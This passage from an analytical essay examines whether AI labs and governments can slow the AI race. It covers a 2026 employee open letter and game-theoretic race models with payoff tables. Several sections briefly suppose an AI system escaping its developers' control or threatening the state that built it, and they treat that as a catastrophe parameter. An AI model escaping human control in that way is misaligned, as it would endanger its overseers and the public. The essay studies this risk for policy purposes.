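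A copy of the list captured that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon and Hubinger signed this request for a way to control the race between the companies. So did Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

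Only about 4% of employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed the letter, according to a rough count reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the share was about 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division. Senior people were over-represented among those who signed.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI took a much stronger view in his comment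 on the statement's website, writing that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers might each be willing to refuse a risky training run if at least half of the others refuse too. But if each believes that only ten others feel this way, nobody refuses. Telling each of them the true figure privately might not be enough, because none could be sure that the others had been told. With a public list, each researcher can learn the figure and see that the others have access to it too.

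This helps if the researchers are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would keep working whatever the list showed.

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes Coxon's announcement, in which he says that many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press but expressed fear in private. A list of signatories could reveal such fear, but the statement made it common knowledge only that more than 1,100 insiders wanted the option of pacing, not how many would accept a slower pace themselves. Mowshowitz admired the wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come, but that breadth also makes each signature less informative.

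Signing was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the language. Some critics suspected that the signatories wanted rules to protect their employers, or were advertising how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), saying that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. They may well be, but slowing every company equally would also suit the companies already in front.

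Employees who could not slow their companies asked the US government to support an international effort, because a country that slows alone faces the same pressure as a company. Passing the problem up was partly justified. Benton notes that companies agreeing to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability, and a government could provide legal cover. But Schulman wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, and employees can ask their own management for a plan without any antitrust risk.

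### What staff can do together

The share of departing researchers that a company can replace, *r*, can fall when many leave together. Suppose a hundred researchers run a company's most advanced projects, and only twenty outsiders could do the same work. If one researcher leaves, the company replaces her and loses nothing. If all hundred leave, it can fill only twenty posts, so *r* falls from 1 to 0.2. Each researcher can truthfully say that her leaving alone would make no difference, even though eighty posts would stay empty if they all left.

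In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong this threat can be. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within days. But Microsoft had promised them jobs, and their shares were likely to be worth more under Altman. Staff who stopped work to slow AI down would have no such offer, and their shares could lose value if they succeeded.

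A conditional pledge would reduce the risk of acting alone. Researchers could promise to refuse a specified kind of training run once, say, half of the relevant staff at every frontier developer had promised the same. Until then, nobody would have to give anything up. The July statement contains no such commitment. Even with a pledge, people could break their word, and developers whose staff had not joined could carry on.

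To organise a pledge across companies, employees would have to talk to their counterparts at rivals, and employers have considerable control over those conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni, who had been doing cross-company work on keeping AI systems monitorable, believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

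It is unclear from the public record who is right. Wang, who had signed the July statement, wrote that the three would not be the last to be fired unless employees took a stand (post reproduced in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, other researchers now have reason to be careful about what they share outside the company, including with the people they would need to organise with.

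## Why does a company that wants to slow down not do so alone?

The chief executive of a frontier developer can order the whole company to slow down, which none of its researchers can do. How much the company would lose depends on how fast its rivals go in response. The payoff table for developers A and B assumed these losses, whereas formal models of AI races derive them from assumptions about speed, safety and risk. These models help to identify the conditions under which a company would benefit from slowing down alone, but they do not estimate how real companies behave.

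### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, which later work still builds on, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish building their AI.

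A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/µ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. Its safety level is therefore µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which means total safety.

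With two teams, and µ and enmity both set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose total safety. But a team that chooses total safety alone wins only one race in eight, which halves its expected payoff to 0.125. The risk of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the rival wins the other seven races with its safety level still at 0.5.

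The next table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, so that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, and lower enmity reduces it or leaves it at zero. However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. For example, if µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

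The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. When they know everything, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by that margin. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its margin divided by the enmity, *e*, the level at which overtaking just stops being worthwhile for the second team. With enmity at 1, a margin of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a margin of 1 or more allows total safety. This supports the common intuition that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

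The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

### Racing for a prize that may not be worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI.

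One paper finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. It also finds that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose.

An invented example shows why a firm may stay in a race that leaves every firm worse off. Each racing firm is equally likely to win, and the winner gets 100 if the race ends safely. In a disaster, every firm loses 40, whether or not it raced. If AGI is never built, every firm gets 0. With two firms and a 30% risk of disaster, each expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 23. With five firms and a 50% risk, each expects 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = −10, so all five would be better off if nobody raced. But if one drops out and the risk falls only to 48%, that firm expects −19.2,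 so it stays in. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, saying that firms race because others are racing and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they were in the market.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. In the five-firm example, this would happen only if a firm's leaving did not change the risk. Leaving lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, so a firm would leave if it stood to lose more than 500 in a disaster. A company convinced that its conduct changes nothing therefore has no reason to respond even to an enormous danger, and the replaceability argument has the same effect on an employee.

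According to the Harris School's account of the model, a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slower and invest more in safety, because its competitors should then slow down too. But they will not always do so.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down too. But with three or more labs, the rivals' odds also move closer to even, where a head start is worth more, which gives them a reason to speed up.

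Gan shows that when one lab slows down, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the basic value, where *N* is the number of labs. Two labs always meet this condition. The prize must be worth more than 3 times the basic value with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. If it is worth less, the rivals speed up instead. A public commitment to slow down is therefore most likely to work when there are few labs.

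Gan also models a race between three labs, using several numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each lab spends half of its compute on making its models more capable. If one lab cuts that share to 0.06%, the level best for all three labs together, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three labs would lower it to 6%.

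Gan's formulas also imply that the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even though it would be much more likely to survive, and its rivals' payoffs would roughly double. A lab that instead reduced its research share from 50% to 10% would lose only 1 or 2% of its expected payoff, because the lower risk of catastrophe would almost make up for its worse odds of winning. The overall risk would fall to 68%. A chief executive could therefore be right that slowing down would give away the lead but wrong that it would leave the company much worse off.

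These results are illustrations. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use exactly half of their compute on research, and the payoffs leave out revenue from customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The effect of the number of firms is also uncertain. Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI model, had reached a different result a year earlier. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional ones make the players less reckless. In Gan's model, more labs speed up the race if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still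 rises in the cases Gan calculates, with up to five labs.

The case for merging labs therefore depends on one way of modelling the race being right. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that consolidation can help in some environments. They also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on market size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have room to work on both safety and new capabilities.

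### A pace that two rivals can keep

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

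Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β. Both therefore earn more when they advance equally, but each would rather be ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh examine a strategy called the pacing profile. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance, possibly zero, above the safety threshold, then stops until safety or its rival catches up with it. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance with it at speed *g*. The leader gives up its lead, and in return its rival also has reason to hold back. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

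In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. The profits of two level firms grow at α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth but brings the hazard, so pacing can be an equilibrium if λ is at least that large. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up more growth by pacing, (1 − *g*)α, because it slows its own progress while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

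If racing adds 20% a year to a firm's profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different figures, in which a leader paces while its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That is only 1.5% less, but it is enough to make racing the better reply to a rival that races. With the same figures, two firms that were level and trusted each other to pace would get 0.40 each.

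When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down. But the hazard has to be very high. A 10% risk of disaster over a decade is about 1% a year, far below the 5% at which pacing becomes possible in the table. Many people would consider such a risk intolerable, but the firms in the model accept it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would pace more readily.

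Faster progress in safety also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then gains less by running ahead of safety. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2% a year. Funding safety research could make restraint more attractive to companies as well as making their models safer.

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, companies work on models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above and profits discounted at 15% a year, the longest tolerable delay is about 4.7 years at a hazard of 7%, but only about one year at 5.5%. Fudenberg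 and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay.

The model has two firms, although the field has more, and its safety threshold advances at the same rate however much they spend on safety. Both firms know exactly where the threshold lies, although real companies don't. In the version with delays, hidden AI systems do no harm until they are released, but a dangerous system could cause damage inside the company that built it.

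### When restraint pays without an enforcer

The models give different answers because they allow different responses to restraint.

| Model | Restraint can pay when | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety costs little speed, enmity is low, or one team is far ahead | Nobody can respond to a rival's caution |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A firm can bind itself and its rivals slow down in reply | Promises that a firm can reverse |
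| Fudenberg and Koh | The hazard is high and each firm can see and match the other's pace | Distrust and hidden progress |

Armstrong and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's newer one appear to contradict each other about information. In the older model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other, because they can use that knowledge only to work out how much safety they must sacrifice. In the newer one, firms can use information to reward restraint and punish racing, so secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that wants to slow down therefore has more reason to prove that it has done so than to publicise how close the race is.

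The two models also treat a lead differently. In the older model, a team with a big lead can be careful and still win, whereas in the newer one the leader has to let its rival catch up, so it gives up more when its lead is bigger. If the winner takes nearly everything, the leader may be willing to use its lead to do safety work but not to give up the lead itself.

Gan describes another way to slow the race without an enforcer. If every lab published all its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to both the prize and the danger. Each would then choose the pace that is best for the group. This goes much further than releasing an open-weight model, because labs would also share the research behind the next one. Gan notes that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can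 read what the labs publish. A lab that withheld its best idea would regain an advantage, so the arrangement would need a way to detect secrets.

### Shareholders and chips

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause at no direct cost and resume at any time. During a pause, a real developer still has to satisfy investors and pay suppliers, and its customers and staff can leave.

Anthropic's November listing valued the company at $1.3 trillion, most of which must reflect profits it has yet to make. If shareholders discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all those profits by six months would reduce the company's value by nearly 5%, or about $60 billion, even if it lost no customers. The loss would be larger if shareholders thought a rival would take the lead in the meantime. Gan's labs discount the future at only 3% a year, so they are more patient than such shareholders would be.

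Private investors can apply the same pressure when a company needs more money, but a listed company sees investors' reaction in its share price every trading day. Employees who hold shares see it too, so a chief executive who slows down could lose support inside the company as well as outside. Listing may also make it easier to slow down, because public companies have to publish audited accounts and disclose important risks, so rivals can see a little more of what they are doing.

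Contracts for compute make slowing down more expensive. Developers contract for chips and data centres well before they need them, and often have to pay whether or not they train a new model. Suppose a company has committed to spending $20 billion a year on compute and uses half of that compute for research. A six-month pause in research would leave it with $5 billion of spare capacity. It could use the chips to serve customers, as the labs do in Gan's model, but it would need enough customers who wanted its existing models while competitors were releasing better ones.

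These pressures reinforce one another. If a pause alarms investors, the company may be unable to pay for the compute it needs to resume, and could have to leave the field permanently. None of the models includes this risk. It matters most for a company that depends on outside money and least for one that can fund AI development from another business, so the developers most willing to slow down may be unable to afford it.

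A rule that applied to every company would reduce the pressure, since shareholders would have less reason to fear that a rival would pull ahead. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may support industry-wide rules partly for this reason. An executive can therefore spend billions on AI while asking for regulation without being hypocritical, though the request may also be self-interested.

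### Competition as a source of safety

Some people think that competition makes AI companies more careful. A hospital or bank has little use for a system that leaks records or invents facts, and a company that releases one may lose the customer to a more reliable rival. One participant in an online discussion of the Armstrong model, *AI arms race*, argued that AI systems would need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

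Suppose we change the model slightly so that a team regains half the speed it gives up for safety, because safer systems work better and attract more customers. With five teams and both µ and enmity at 1, this doubles each team's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. If teams regain all of the lost speed, every team chooses total safety, however many rivals it has.

Competing companies also take more care when a careless company suffers most from its own mistakes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster that affects every firm equally. If the firm responsible instead loses an extra 1, as much as a success would have earned it, the safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.7 with five teams and reaches 1 with two. Lawsuits and lost customers could have this effect after an ordinary accident.

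People who take this view may distrust an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If rivalry makes products reliable, companies that agree to slow down may also feel less need to improve them.

The argument that competition makes AI safer is strongest for failures that customers notice and companies survive. Customers can compare how often two systems make mistakes in everyday work, but they can't easily compare the chance that each will one day cause a catastrophe. A company also can't be sued or lose sales after a disaster that destroys it and its competitors. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while leaving companies with too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

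## Is the race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

A company that wants a limit on how fast its whole industry develops AI needs a government to impose one, and the government may refuse because it fears a foreign rival. The US and Chinese governments matter most in the AI race. In the second half of 2026, both publicly stated their views on slowing down. Researchers disagree about whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

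### What the two governments say

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), he blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen". He said the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

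He soon went further, calling efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", as quoted in Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026). According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he also told Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

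Trump's tone softened in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS he did not "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. But at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. He also told NBC that he and Xi Jinping had agreed, during his visit to China, that at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

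His administration had already become somewhat more cautious than his speeches suggest. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes two directives from June, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, as a change from the free hand AI companies had before.

China's government did not welcome Amodei's essay either. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

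The essay gave Chinese readers some reason to think so. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. To a government that is behind, a slowdown combined with chip controls can look like an attempt to keep it behind permanently.

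Chinese officials make their own case for governing AI. In June, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Xi gave a speech in Shanghai the next month on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). In September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security. No American or Chinese official offered to slow down in any of these statements.

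Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do. A state that planned to race would still praise cooperation if that might slow its rival, and one that would gladly hold back might talk tough to get better terms. Formal models avoid this problem by starting from what each state stands to gain and lose, though those gains and losses are assumptions.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

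*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, models a race between two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, representing the danger of a hastily built AGI.

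Suppose coming first is worth *A* = 100, coming second is worth *B* = 20, and *x* is 20%. A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra 30 percentage points are worth 24. In symbols, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects 60 if neither accelerates and 50 if both do, but a country that accelerates alone gets 74 and leaves its rival with 26. If *c* is 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, less than the 60 each expects if neither accelerates. The game is then a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from accelerating alone is larger than *c*, and their study, despite its title, doesn't conclude that it must be one.

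In this model a country never benefits from holding back alone, however large *c* is. If its rival accelerates, both countries bear the full cost anyway, so the one that holds back loses its chance of coming first without becoming any safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), allows risks to accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

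Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose their pace again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Suppose both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and that their income from AI before AGI arrives is the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first gains its 24-point advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round. But it makes the 10-point loss certain, because AGI will arrive eventually and both countries will be accelerating when it does. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, accelerating first brings an expected gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 10, so a country does better by keeping to the baseline pace, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

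With these figures, a state does better by racing than by holding back once the chance of AGI in each round exceeds about 42%. Two governments that think AGI is many years away can therefore hold each other to a slower pace more easily than two that expect it next year.

### A hostile rival close behind

The two countries in RAND's model are identical. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), one state starts with more technical knowledge than the other, and both learn more over time. Each can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use a more powerful version that it understands less well. Using the powerful version improves a state's odds of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

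The draft, subtitled *International Races for Risky Technologies*, opens with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead with the bomb partly to fear that Nazi Germany was building one. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb is a better explanation for why the project started than for why it continued.

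A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it doesn't take them. If it is closer and regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe, it cuts corners on safety, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, whereas between less hostile states it rises. Stafford and colleagues find that enmity either has no effect or makes a disaster more likely. They doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think that Russia might.

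They also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state uses a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster because the powerful one has a 40% chance. If researchers reduce the 40% to 15%, the state may switch to the powerful system, and the overall risk triples. The switch makes everyone safer only if researchers get the powerful system's risk below 5%. Research is most likely to backfire when enmity is low, because bitter enemies would already be using the powerful system.

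Stafford and colleagues' model has too many choices to fit into a two-by-two table, but it supports the central intuition behind the prisoner's dilemma that hostile states will take risks they would avoid if they were alone. It also suggests that how strong the dilemma is depends on which states are racing. The United States and China are not as close as the United States and Britain, but they trade heavily and are not at war.

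### When the prize is the danger

Some advocates of racing argue that superintelligence would be so powerful that the United States cannot let a rival build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. He thought this would make any treaty on superintelligence unstable, since each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

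In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of the assumptions behind this view: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. They argue that racing is a bad idea if both are true.

They reason that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would give other states time to build systems of their own. The leap would also have to be large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. A government could not count on controlling such a system, because one that improves that quickly is the hardest kind to control, and one that could defeat another superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it.

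A rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to stop it by force. China, for example, might attack American data centres with cyberweapons or missiles before the project was finished, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China could fail to notice how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project could stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China could believe it might win the race, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

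Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its system, whoever commanded that system would have unprecedented power over fellow citizens. An American project intended to protect liberal democracy could therefore destroy it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

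Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. If a government only wants better weapons and a stronger economy than its rival, the rival has less reason to go to war over a data centre. Katzke and Futerman note that most American policymakers in 2024 wanted a general technological lead rather than a race to superintelligence. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is closer to the view they criticise.

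They also don't estimate how likely each danger is. If a government thought that racing carried a 5% chance of war or loss of control, but that holding back carried a 50% chance of permanent subordination to a rival, it could accept everything they write about the dangers and still race.

### How the chance of losing control changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, explicitly includes the chance that a state loses control of its AI system. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one does, it either wins at the other's expense or loses control, which is a disaster for both. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

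Suppose winning is worth 10, being beaten is worth −10, and losing control is worth −90. The table shows what one state can expect if it thinks the chance of losing control is 5% or 20%.

| Payoff to one state | 5% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance for each state that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the other holds back | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 | −32.4 |
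| Holds back while the other races | −14 | −26 | −26 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | No conflict |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, but at 20% a state does better to hold back if the other does too. The change happens at 10%, which is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from a disaster, or 10 ÷ (10 + 90). The worse a government thinks a disaster would be, the smaller the chance of disaster needed to turn the game into a stag hunt.

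In the first two columns, only the system that finishes first can cause a disaster, so a state that stops while its rival races gives up the prize without reducing the danger. The last column drops this assumption. If each racing state has its own 20% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of two does so is 36%. A state then does better to hold back even if its rival races, and neither government needs assurance from the other. With these payoffs, the conflict disappears once each state's own risk exceeds about 11%. The result therefore depends largely on whether a second dangerous project would add to the risk or finish too late to matter.

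The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. That threshold is roughly right if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, but it is too high for a government that thinks extinction is much worse than that. Ash also argued that a state which holds back can't retaliate once its rival has switched on a working superintelligence. This makes it more dangerous to trust the wrong partner, but it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a careful partner becomes no more attractive.

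The values in the table are open to dispute. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might cure ageing, so a leader who expects to die without it could value winning almost as highly as avoiding disaster. If winning were worth 90 instead of 10, the chance of losing control would have to reach 50% before a state would hold back for a careful rival.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

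In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a government would pause work on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all version a safe defeat is worth 0. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both states lose *C*. A state that pauses and wins avoids this risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win.

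The results depend on *C* and on how far one state is ahead. The next table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which capability largely decides the winner. The left-hand column shows the leader's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
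| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

For equal states, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. If one state has a large lead, there is no stag hunt. When *C* is 2, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will pause even if its rival races, because pausing lowers its chance only to 62%. Two equal states with the same view of the danger might both race, because pausing alone would cut either state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

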